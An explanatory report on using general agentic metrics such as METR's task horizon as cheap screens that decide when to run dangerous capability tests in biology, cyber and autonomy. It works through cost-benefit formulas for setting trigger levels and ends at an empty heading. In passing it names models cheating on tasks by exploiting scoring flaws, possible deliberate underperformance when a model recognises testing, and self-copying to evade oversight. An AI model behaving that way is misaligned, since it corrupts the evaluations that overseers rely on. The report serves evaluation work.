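# General agentic metrics as screening triggers for dangerous capability tests

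## Why AI models are tested in two stages

A dangerous capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model could cause severe harm or help a person cause it. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier models, run these tests before release and sometimes during training, because much of what makes a model useful also makes it risky. For example, a model that can troubleshoot a laboratory protocol for a vaccine researcher may be able to do the same for someone who wants to make a pathogen. Some tests run automatically on a computer, while others need dozens of human participants and a working laboratory. Some developers and policy proposals therefore split testing into two stages, in which a cheap general measurement comes first and the expensive tests follow only if the score is high enough.

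### What the tests look for

A domain test is an in-depth assessment of one dangerous capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compares the safety policies of twelve AI companies. The three most common concerns were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, lists slightly broader domains in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025): chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyber threats; and "advanced autonomous behavior".

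In biology, testers mainly want to know how much a model lowers the skill an attacker needs. They may ask it to troubleshoot virology experiments and compare its answers with experts' answers, or they may measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model's help than without it.

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) says that cyber tests mainly assess whether a model lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and whether it can carry out a whole attack alone. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model has to break into a small isolated system and retrieve a hidden token. In a cyber range, it has to move from machine to machine across a larger simulated network. Both differ from real attacks because the model is given its goal, and the ranges may have no defenders.

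Autonomy tests differ from the other dangerous capability tests because they concern a harm with no historical precedent. Evaluators give the model long software or research tasks and score it against skilled humans. The concern is that a model could speed up AI development faster than anyone can oversee it, or copy itself across servers and keep itself running. Some of this risk exists before release, since a model with such skills could act in unexpected ways inside the developer's own systems.

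Domain tests check whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared contain such thresholds, most of them defined in words rather than numbers. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. Someone then has to decide which test results meet that description, which can be interpreted in many ways. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the companies have no common definition of "significant" uplift in cyber, and that it remains unclear which combination of evidence would settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

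### Three kinds of assessment and what they cost

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025) is the fullest public account of how developers do this work, and it describes emerging practice across the industry. The Forum's *Publications* list, which runs to July 2026, has no later general report on the subject. The 2025 report sorts assessments into three kinds.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already examined. Suppose the developer judged the older model safe enough to release without safeguards, and the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks, usually marked automatically). The developer then infers that the new model is safe enough too. The older model may instead have safeguards. If the new model is about as capable and gets the same safeguards,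 the developer applies the earlier judgment to it. Most of this is automated, and the fuller text of the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* says that developers can finish it within days.

In a bottleneck assessment, experts first identify a step that stops most would-be attackers. The usual example is hands-on laboratory skill. Testers then check whether the model removes that obstacle, using harder benchmarks, red-teaming (experts attempting deliberate misuse) and sometimes controlled trials. They need a version of the model that rarely refuses, and they must work on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out the model's best performance. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessing a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings are worrying. If the model does not remove the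 obstacle, the developer can treat the risk as sufficiently low. That conclusion depends on the experts having chosen the right obstacle, and two models with complementary strengths might together overcome one that neither could overcome alone.

Threat simulation assessments reproduce much of an attack from end to end, with safe substitutes for the dangerous parts. In biology, this usually means a trial in which some human participants have access to the model and others do not. The Frontier Model Forum considers these assessments the most direct measure of risk widely available, but says they are "extremely resource intensive" and may not be feasible for every model. It suggests running them periodically to gauge the general state of risk and applying the results to similar models.

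One such trial shows why they are expensive. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions in a biosafety level 2 laboratory, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received no protocols and had to work out which reagents they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

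Four of the 77 people with model access (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. However, the group with models tended to get further through the intermediate steps. A later statistical analysis pooled all the tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a modest hindrance to a sizeable benefit. Even with this much effort, the result was imprecise because so few people finished, and it applies only to the models of mid-2025.

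The trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year, according to a post by a member of the research team (METR, 2026). Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

The same post disputes that money is the main obstacle. By its estimates, two leading biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million to build, which is in the same range as the trial, and skilled staff are scarcer than money. This seems right about the cost of building a test, but screening depends more on the time and effort needed to repeat it. A developer can run an existing benchmark on next month's model in days, while a new trial needs new participants and more weeks in the laboratory. METR notes that adding a second model to a trial already under way is easy, though that only helps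 if the second model exists by then. The benchmark's advantage also shrinks when models outgrow it within months, as they have been doing in biology.

### From one assessment to the next

The Frontier Model Forum arranges the three kinds of assessment in a sequence. For a model behind the frontier, a relative assessment can usually show that it has not reached a capability threshold. If that comparison is inconclusive, the developer runs a bottleneck assessment. If the model gets past every obstacle the experts could identify, the developer may then run a threat simulation to estimate the size of the risk and whether the planned safeguards would be adequate. The Forum presents this order as a conceptual guide. In practice, developers may run several kinds in parallel, or run a human trial early to check whether they have picked the right obstacles.

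Developers exclude some models before any of this testing begins. Some developers set a minimum amount of training computation and exempt models below it, unless a model has specialised capabilities, as a model of biological sequences might. Developers also typically exempt models they expect to stay well below the frontier on broad indicators, such as general reasoning benchmarks and real-world task completion. The Frontier Model Forum regards this early screening as "sufficient evidence of lower risk". That is a strong claim to base on broad indicators, especially as the wording allows developers to rely on what they expect of a model instead of measuring it.

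The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 cyber report also suggests testing in stages, in a similar order. Training computation serves as a first signal that a model is in scope, and benchmarks against a reference model are then used to see whether its general capability has materially changed. The Forum's earlier brief, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), is more sceptical of the first step. It argues that computation is at best an initial filter, since a cut-off may exclude small models with harmful capabilities and overwhelm evaluators with large harmless ones.

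### An example with ten models

An example with invented scores and findings makes those two errors easier to see. A developer scores ten models from 0 to 100 on a general agentic metric, which measures how well a model carries out multi-step tasks across many subjects and is not tied to one kind of harm. (A real developer might use the task horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.) This cheap first measurement is the screen. The developer sets the trigger level, the score at or above which domain tests must follow, at 50.

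| Screen scores | Domain tests run? | What the tests find, or would have found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 83 | Yes | Dangerous | Caught |
| 52, 61 | Yes | Not dangerous | False alarms |
| 38 | No | Dangerous | Missed case |
| 12, 18, 25, 31, 44 | No | Not dangerous | Rightly passed over |

The developer pays for four rounds of domain tests instead of ten. Two of the four are false alarms, where a model scores above the trigger level but turns out not to be dangerous in the domain tests. The model at 38 is a missed case, where a model scores below the trigger level but a domain test would have shown it to be dangerous. Perhaps its maker trained it heavily on virology, which did little to raise its general score. Lowering the trigger level to 35 would catch it but require two more rounds of tests.

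In practice, nobody can fill in the third column for the untested models. False alarms appear in the budget and in the test reports, so a developer can count them. A missed case goes unnoticed unless someone tests the model anyway, or until someone misuses it. A developer who looked only at its own records would therefore tend to conclude that its trigger level was too low. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, says that developers may prefer to include too many models, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

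### What a score can trigger

In the example, a high score leads to more tests. Scores can also lead to stronger safeguards or legal duties, and published frameworks do not always distinguish between these consequences. The Frontier Model Forum, for instance, describes thresholds as the point at which a model may need "further assessments and/or enhanced safeguards".

Safeguards normally depend on the results of the domain tests. If a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer has to strengthen its security or its protections against misuse before release, and some frameworks then require a judgment on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an "if-then" structure. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires a "large frontier developer" to publish and follow a framework that describes its thresholds for catastrophic risk.

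When a general score triggers only tests, a false alarm wastes the evaluators' time. If the score switched on safeguards directly, a false alarm could make a harmless model refuse legitimate questions from scientists. The trigger level can therefore be much more cautious when the score leads only to tests. This report covers screens of that kind, in which a general score decides whether domain tests take place.

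### The assumption underneath

Two-stage testing assumes that a model that is weak in general is also weak in the dangerous domains. A low general score is evidence about a model's untested abilities in virology or network intrusion only if this assumption holds.

The Frontier Model Forum relies on this assumption in its advice on choosing benchmarks. It favours foundational skills such as mathematical reasoning and scientific understanding because, it says, these "correlate strongly with performance across specialized domains". METR also notes that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across domains, but only in a footnote and without figures.

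The Forum's report itself describes exceptions. Two models can perform alike on general tests even though one has improved in a narrow area that matters for a threat. A new ability, such as accepting a form of input that makes a model more useful in laboratory work, may also call for thorough testing even if the model's general scores are below those of frontier models. The report does not state how common such cases are.

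In the trial by Hong and colleagues, models that did very well on biology benchmarks gave novices little measurable help in completing the work. This gives reason to expect false alarms from a screen based on benchmark scores. The trial included only frontier models, so it provides little evidence on missed cases, which has to come from domain tests on models with low or middling general scores. The rest of this report compares the assumption with the available evidence separately for autonomy, cyber and biology, because a general score may not be an equally good guide to all three.

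## The general measures that can serve as a screen

Most discussion of screening concerns one general agentic metric, the task horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). It measures tasks by the time skilled people need to complete them. A two-hour horizon means that the model can manage tasks that take skilled people two hours, not that it can work unattended for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

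### How METR computes a task horizon

The original suite contained 170 tasks in software, machine learning and related research. In one of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, the model has to identify which of four files is a shell script. In a task of about an hour, it has to write a program that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

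METR first hired professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and timed them on these tasks. It recorded more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. Only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and METR left out the failures because people often failed for reasons that do not apply to a model. The researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves.

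A task horizon depends heavily on whose completion times are used. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. A one-hour horizon is closer to what a capable newcomer could do in an hour than to what an experienced employee could.

The models then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. METR counts each run as a success or a failure. Where a task has a continuous score, it sets a cut-off that represents human performance. Finally, it fits a curve for each model:

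p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% task horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is σ(0), or one half. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. METR estimates an average β of roughly 0.6 on its suite, so doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by about 1.8.

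Suppose an invented model makes 20 runs at each of five task lengths.

| Human time | Successes in 20 runs | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 18 | 9 to 1 |
| 16 minutes | 15 | 3 to 1 |
| 64 minutes | 10 | 1 to 1 |
| 256 minutes | 5 | 1 to 3 |
| 1,024 minutes | 2 | 1 to 9 |

Tasks in each row are four times as long as those in the row before, which is two doublings, and the odds of success fall by a factor of three. So e²ᵝ = 3, and β is about 0.55. The 50% horizon is 64 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which the curve reaches about 2.5 doublings below 64 minutes, at roughly 11 minutes. This is nearly six times shorter, consistent with Kwa and colleagues, who found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

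Now suppose the model had succeeded in six of the 20 longest runs instead of two. Refitting the curve raises the 50% horizon to about 92 minutes but lowers the 80% horizon to about 8 minutes. The 80% horizon falls even though the model did better because the curve has only two parameters and cannot bend separately at each end, a weakness that METR acknowledges. If a framework set its trigger level on the 80% horizon, a model could drop below that level after improving on long tasks.

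Time horizons at higher success rates cannot be measured yet. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, extended the same curve to 99% and found that a one-hour horizon fell to less than a minute, though it called this a naive extrapolation. METR thinks actually measuring the 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. This may matter less for a screen than for automating jobs, since a person misusing a model can often try again.

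METR estimates the uncertainty in a horizon by redrawing its sample at random 10,000 times, choosing groups of related tasks, then tasks, then runs, and recomputing the horizon each time. It reports the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Measuring one more model takes much less work than building the suite, but the work is still substantial. METR now first adjusts the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps, on a small set of practice tasks. It then launches six runs for each task in the main suite, about 1,000 in total. These should take a day, but software breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated. METR estimates that the whole process takes one to two weeks or more. That is shorter than a laboratory trial, but similar to the few days to two weeks that the Frontier Model Forum gives for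 a bottleneck assessment near a threshold. If a developer has to measure a new task horizon each time, screening may save little.

### Other candidates for the screen

A composite index costs less because it reuses scores that already exist. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted one equation to all of them:

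score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The equation resembles the one for the task horizon, except that evaluators estimate difficulty statistically instead of by timing humans. They can use it to compare two models without running both on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks.

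The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes two points on it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) gives these as Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Fitting the scale takes seconds, and the main work is collecting enough scores. Ho and colleagues excluded models with three or fewer scores.

They also checked the scale against task horizons by fitting a line on about 60% of the models that METR had measured and testing it on the rest. The capability estimate accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85), compared with a median R² of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare. This suggests that a developer who cannot spend two weeks measuring a horizon could estimate it from the index, at least when the models range widely in ability.

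A third option is to run a fixed suite of general benchmarks and combine the results. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of summarising a model in one number. They fitted the relationship between each measure and benchmark scores on earlier models, then used it to predict the scores of later ones. The typical error was about 7 percentage points for a combined score from other benchmarks, 8 for ratings from public votes on which of two models answered better, 10 for training computation, and nearly 15 for release date alone. The public ratings do not saturate, but a developer would have to put the model in front of many users to get a rating.

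The simplest option is a single coding benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software issues from large open-source projects, was a standard choice in 2025. When Ho and colleagues used it to predict the task horizons of held-out models, R² was negative, so guessing the average would have been more accurate. This is surprising because the benchmark and the horizon both measure software work, though the small number of models with both scores may explain some of it. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on the benchmark than its general capability implied and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower, which they read as weak evidence that companies train for different things.

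| Measure | Work for each new model | Main weakness as a screen |
|---|---|---|
| Task horizon | About 1,000 runs over one to two weeks or more | Few long tasks, so wide intervals |
| Composite index | Scores on at least four benchmarks | Hides a strength in one domain |
| Suite of general benchmarks | Several mostly automatic tests | Stops working as the tests saturate |
| Single coding benchmark | One automatic test | Depends heavily on specialised training and on the scaffold |

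### What makes a benchmark usable

A benchmark can only work as a screen while models still get different scores on it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measures this by the spread of scores among models of the same period. When that spread approaches zero, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer rank those models. A benchmark that is too hard can't rank them either, because every model scores close to zero.

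Epoch AI distinguishes benchmarks on which scores climb steeply with general capability from those on which they climb gradually. Gradual benchmarks separate models over a wide range of capability, while steep ones saturate quickly. A steep benchmark can work as well for a screen, because the evaluator only has to tell models apart near the trigger level, and a steep benchmark does that very well if its sensitive range includes that level. If the trigger level moves, the evaluator will need to replace a steep benchmark sooner than a gradual one.

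Noise is the next problem. A model may succeed in one run and fail in the next, which an evaluator can reduce by repeating the run. The choice of tasks also affects the score, and repetition does not help with that. METR gives an example from GPT-5, whose horizon was around two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied only on the rest. Running the first two groups again would add nothing. An evaluator would need more tasks to find out whether the suite happened to contain an unusual number that suited GPT-5.

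Even a precise benchmark is useless as a screen if its score doesn't help predict abilities outside the benchmark. The rest of the evidence concerns how well general scores predict those abilities.

### Task horizons in other domains

METR's original tasks came almost entirely from software and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some way of estimating how long the tasks take people. Where only an overall score was available, it assumed a β of 0.6 and solved for the horizon that would produce that score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%.

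Science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming and METR's software tasks all had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, where a model operates a graphical interface, were 40 to 100 times shorter. They were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. One computer-use benchmark's own error analysis traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, so a single weak skill may explain much of the gap. Self-driving horizons grew more slowly, doubling about 0.6 times a year.

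In some domains the method did not work. Models answered questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, so video length was a poor guide to difficulty. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job was not significantly related to whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

A screen could still work despite a large gap between domains. If every model's computer-use horizon were one-fiftieth of its software horizon, a developer could measure the software horizon and divide by 50. The estimate would be wrong for models that depart from the usual ratio. METR's comparison provides little evidence about such models, because METR fitted each trend only to models that had set a new record in that domain. Two abilities that both improve over time will appear correlated even if the model that leads in one is behind in the other.

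Epoch AI gives an extreme example of a time horizon that does not carry over to other tasks. If researchers in the early 1990s had chosen chess as their task, a similar calculation would have given computers horizons of hours or days. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative, but the result would not have been a sensible basis for deciding whether a chess program needed a biology test. Today's language models are far more general than chess programs, though how much more is an empirical question. METR listed benchmarks of dangerous capabilities, including one on laboratory protocols, as possible future experiments.

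### A common factor behind benchmark scores

Several studies approach the question with statistics borrowed from intelligence testing. If people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, a single number can summarise much of the difference between them. Principal component analysis finds that number by calculating the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. It also gives the share of the variation captured.

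*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, among other things. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three captured about 97%. The second component emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected programming.

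Other studies use related methods and get broadly similar results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Epoch AI compared benchmarks two at a time and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. (A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.) Benchmarks from different categories agreed nearly as well (0.68) as those from the same category (0.79).

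Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found the lowest share, with the first component capturing about half of the variation. Epoch AI included only benchmarks created since 2023, which probably lowered the share by removing many older, weaker models. It also found a second component, of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it did well at agentic tasks and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Two models with the same general score may therefore differ most in agentic skill, which a general agentic metric is supposed to measure.

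Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the common factor. Models may have one underlying ability, so that improving it helps with every task. Alternatively, the abilities may be separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same either way. Epoch AI regards the Claude component as weak evidence for the second explanation.

If one underlying ability explains the correlation, a low general score is good evidence of low ability in virology. If developers build each ability separately, the correlation lasts only as long as they all keep working on all of them, and it would not hold for a developer that put most of its effort into one field.

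### From general scores to dangerous ones

Benchmarks of mathematics and coding only show that ordinary abilities are correlated. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) provides a more direct test. It examines whether safety benchmarks merely track general ability, and one of those benchmarks is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

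One study computed a general capability score for 26 chat models from 12 ordinary benchmarks, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on a test of hazardous knowledge. The correlation was 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. (The published values are negative because the study scored the test so that less hazardous knowledge counted as safer.) By comparison, pairs of ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675. Some of that difference is expected, because a score that combines 12 benchmarks is less noisy than any single one.

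This is the best statistical support for the assumption behind two-stage testing, but it has two limits. First, the models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of early 2024, and almost any knowledge test would rank such different models in roughly the same order. Training computation did just as well as the general score, with correlations of 0.911 for biology, 0.830 for chemistry and 0.857 for cybersecurity. Second, the benchmark tests only knowledge, and in the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices got little measurable help from knowledgeable models.

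There is also some evidence on agents. Ruan and colleagues used simple benchmarks to predict scores on two collections of agentic tasks. They fitted the relationship on weaker models and accurately predicted the scores of the best models, which they had left out. These were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection and only GPT-4 on the other, so the method was tested on very few cases. Both predictions gave programming ability a lot of weight.

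Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, by first predicting a general rating and then predicting the cyber score from it. They measured the 8-point error for the general rating on six general benchmarks but did not run the same check on the cyber forecasts, so the error there could be larger.

### Why the correlation may fail at the frontier

A developer uses a screen to decide whether to run dangerous capability tests on new models, many of which have similar general scores. A correlation measured across hundreds of models of very different ability can be much weaker among models with similar scores. Height and weight, for instance, correlate well across the whole population, but height is little help in guessing who is heaviest in a room where everyone is between 178 and 180 centimetres tall.

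Statisticians call this restriction of range, and there is a standard formula for it. Let r be the correlation across all models, and let u be the spread of general scores in the smaller group divided by the spread in the full group. If the scatter around the trend is the same everywhere, the correlation in the smaller group is:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.87 and a group whose general scores spread only a quarter as widely, r′ is about 0.40. The correlation falls because the general score varies less, while the specialised strengths and weaknesses vary as much as before.

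Epoch AI warns about the same effect in its own figures. The models with measured task horizons range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. Epoch AI also notes that current models differ on task horizons and on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, even though both correlate well with other benchmarks overall.

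Krakauer tried to measure the change directly by grouping models by period and repeating the component analysis within each group. The first component captured 92% of the variation across four benchmarks among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following months, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when models trained for extended reasoning arrived. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.90 in the first group to 0.43 in the last.

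The direction fits Epoch AI's warning, but these numbers are very weak evidence. Krakauer calls the result provisional, and with only four models, a single unusual score can overturn it. The four benchmarks were also old by then. If strong models all scored close to the maximum on some of them, the remaining differences would be largely noise, and correlations would fall even if the models were no more specialised than before. Repeating the analysis with more models and harder benchmarks would be useful.

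Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models in their data lay within about 0.2 units of each other on their capability scale. Under their conversion formula, that gap equals a factor of about two in task horizon, which is no larger than the usual uncertainty in a single horizon measurement. A screen can separate these models from much weaker ones, but it can hardly rank them and is a poor guide to which of the ten is most dangerous in a particular field.

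### When the measurement itself fails

Time horizon measurements are often much less precise than a trigger level stated in hours. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is more than eleven times the lower. If a framework had set its trigger level at four hours, this estimate would have triggered domain tests, even though the data were also consistent with a true value well below four hours.

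The interval is wide because the suite contains few tasks that take people longer than two hours, and the best models now fail mainly on those. Most of the longer tasks also lack human timings, so their lengths are estimates. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The intervals used to extend by a factor of about two in each direction, but they have grown as models improved, so the metric is now least precise for the models that most need screening.

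Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable. If the suite happens to contain unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon rises, so part of the error cancels out when an evaluator compares two models that attempted the same suite. This is a reason to set the trigger relative to a model that has already been through domain tests, for example at that model's horizon, and to remeasure both models whenever the suite changes. METR still cautions against reading much into a lead of 10% or 20%.

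Cheating is a more awkward problem. A model may get a task marked as complete without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Reviewers at METR then have to decide whether to re-score the run as a failure, which would lower the model's time horizon.

In the invented example above, four extra successes in 100 runs raised the 50% horizon from 64 to 92 minutes, so scoring just a few cheating runs differently could move a model across a trigger level. Neither way of scoring them is quite right, because a run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it can do the task, and finding the flaw may take considerable skill. Since a screen is only used to decide whether to run more tests, the cautious choice is to count these runs as successes.

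An outside measurement may also be missing when a developer needs it. In its May 2026 update, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published time horizon. METR has limited capacity and does not promise to cover every release.

Weak elicitation can lower any of these scores. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. If a developer sets the trigger level using carefully elicited scores and then screens new models with a basic scaffold, it will miss some models that should trigger further tests. The developer therefore needs to put similar effort into elicitation each time, even though the first stage is meant to take little effort. A model could also deliberately underperform if it recognised that it was being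 tested, and a better scaffold would not necessarily reveal this.

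## Setting the trigger level

After choosing a screen, a developer has to decide which score triggers domain tests. The right level depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, and on how well the general score predicts the dangerous skill.

### When a domain test is worth its cost

Take a model with screen score s that nobody has yet tested for danger. Let p(s) be the chance that a model with this score is dangerous, and q the chance that the domain test detects the danger if it is there. L is the loss that the developer avoids by finding out in time, and C is the cost of the test, including staff time and any delay to the release. If the developer runs the test, it pays C for certain and avoids L with probability p(s) × q. The test is therefore worth running when

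p(s) × q × L > C

or, dividing both sides by q × L, when p(s) > C / (q × L). The right-hand side is a break-even chance. If p(s) rises with the score, the trigger level should be the score at which p(s) reaches it.

Suppose a test costs $200,000 and detects danger 80% of the time when it is present. If detecting it avoids a loss of $10 million, the break-even chance of danger is 2.5%, or one in 40. That chance falls to one in 400 for a loss of $100 million and one in 4,000 for a loss of $1 billion.

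L is smaller than the damage from a catastrophe, because a dangerous model might never cause one and safeguards might not stop it. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, a dangerous model without safeguards has a 2% chance of causing it, and safeguards would halve that chance, then L is $1 billion. C also varies between tests. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million. With the same q and an L of $1 billion, the break-even chance for a test at that price is about one in 420. An expensive test should therefore have a higher trigger level than a cheap one, even when both are for the same danger.

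Medicine has used this reasoning since the 1970s, when Pauker and Kassirer introduced it for decisions about treatment. Doctors call the break-even chance the test threshold. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, derive a version that also counts the harm of treating healthy people after a false positive. The equivalent for AI is a domain test that wrongly finds a harmless model dangerous, so that its developer adds safeguards nobody needed. If this happens with probability f and costs H, the break-even chance becomes

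(C + fH) / (qL + fH)

With f at 5%, H at $2 million and L at $100 million, the break-even chance rises from 0.25% to about 0.37%. It rises by about half because fH, the expected cost of wrongly flagging a harmless model, is half of C. The simpler rule is a fair approximation only when fH is small compared with C.

Malaria testing shows how much the threshold for using a test depends on the severity of a missed case. In *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013) calculated thresholds for feverish patients in rural Burkina Faso. They estimated the excess risk of death from untreated malaria at 3.7% for children under five and 0.14% for everyone older. Without counting financial costs, a rapid test in the dry season was worth using once the chance of malaria reached 0.08% in a young child, compared with 1.8% in an older patient.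 Including the costs of the test and the treatment raised the threshold for young children to 1.0%.

Bisoffi and colleagues also calculated an upper limit, the probability of malaria above which a doctor should treat without testing. In the rainy season 63% of feverish young children had malaria, so even a negative result would not have justified withholding the drug. A developer that is almost certain a model is dangerous is in a similar position. The Frontier Model Forum says that some developers may put safeguards in place pre-emptively and continue detailed assessments during a limited release.

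People who set such thresholds by intuition tend to set them much higher than the formula would. In the tuberculosis studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, the calculated threshold for treatment was a 2–3% chance of disease, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%. One suggested reason is that doctors give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they fail to prevent. The reviewers don't treat the gap purely as a mistake, since doctors may be responding to pressures that the formula leaves out, such as overstretched clinics. Still, a developer choosing a trigger level by intuition could easily set it too high, because false alarms are much more visible than missed cases.

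### How good the domain test is

The value of q is also uncertain. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, treat danger as a position on a single scale and give the tests a detection rate at each point on it. If the rate is a constant k and a model is x units past the capability threshold, the chance that the tests fail to notice is

e^(−kx)

Tests can therefore easily miss a model just past the threshold, but are much less likely to miss one far beyond it.

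In an illustration by Bova and colleagues, danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. As danger rises to the top of the scale, the weaker of two sets of tests has just under a 10% chance of never detecting that models have crossed the threshold. That chance becomes 40% if the detection rate drops to 0.1 at level 6 and above, as it might if nobody had paid for harder tests. It exceeds 80% if the threshold lies in the poorly tested region. These numbers are only illustrative. The researchers assume that tests never produce false positives, and they found it too difficult to infer detection rates from published evaluations.

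If q falls from 80% to 20%, the break-even chance quadruples, so the decision rule recommends fewer tests when the tests are worse. That much is correct, since a test that rarely detects anything isn't worth much. But the developer should take it as a reason to build a better test, not as evidence that the untested models are safe.

The rule also undervalues false alarms. It treats a domain test on a harmless model as wasted effort, but the result shows how far the model is from the threshold. Bova and colleagues argue that evaluators who focus only on detecting a crossing lose sight of the trend leading up to it, and may then underinvest in tests because nothing seems to be happening. So the trigger level should probably be somewhat lower than the formula implies.

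### How many dangerous models a trigger misses

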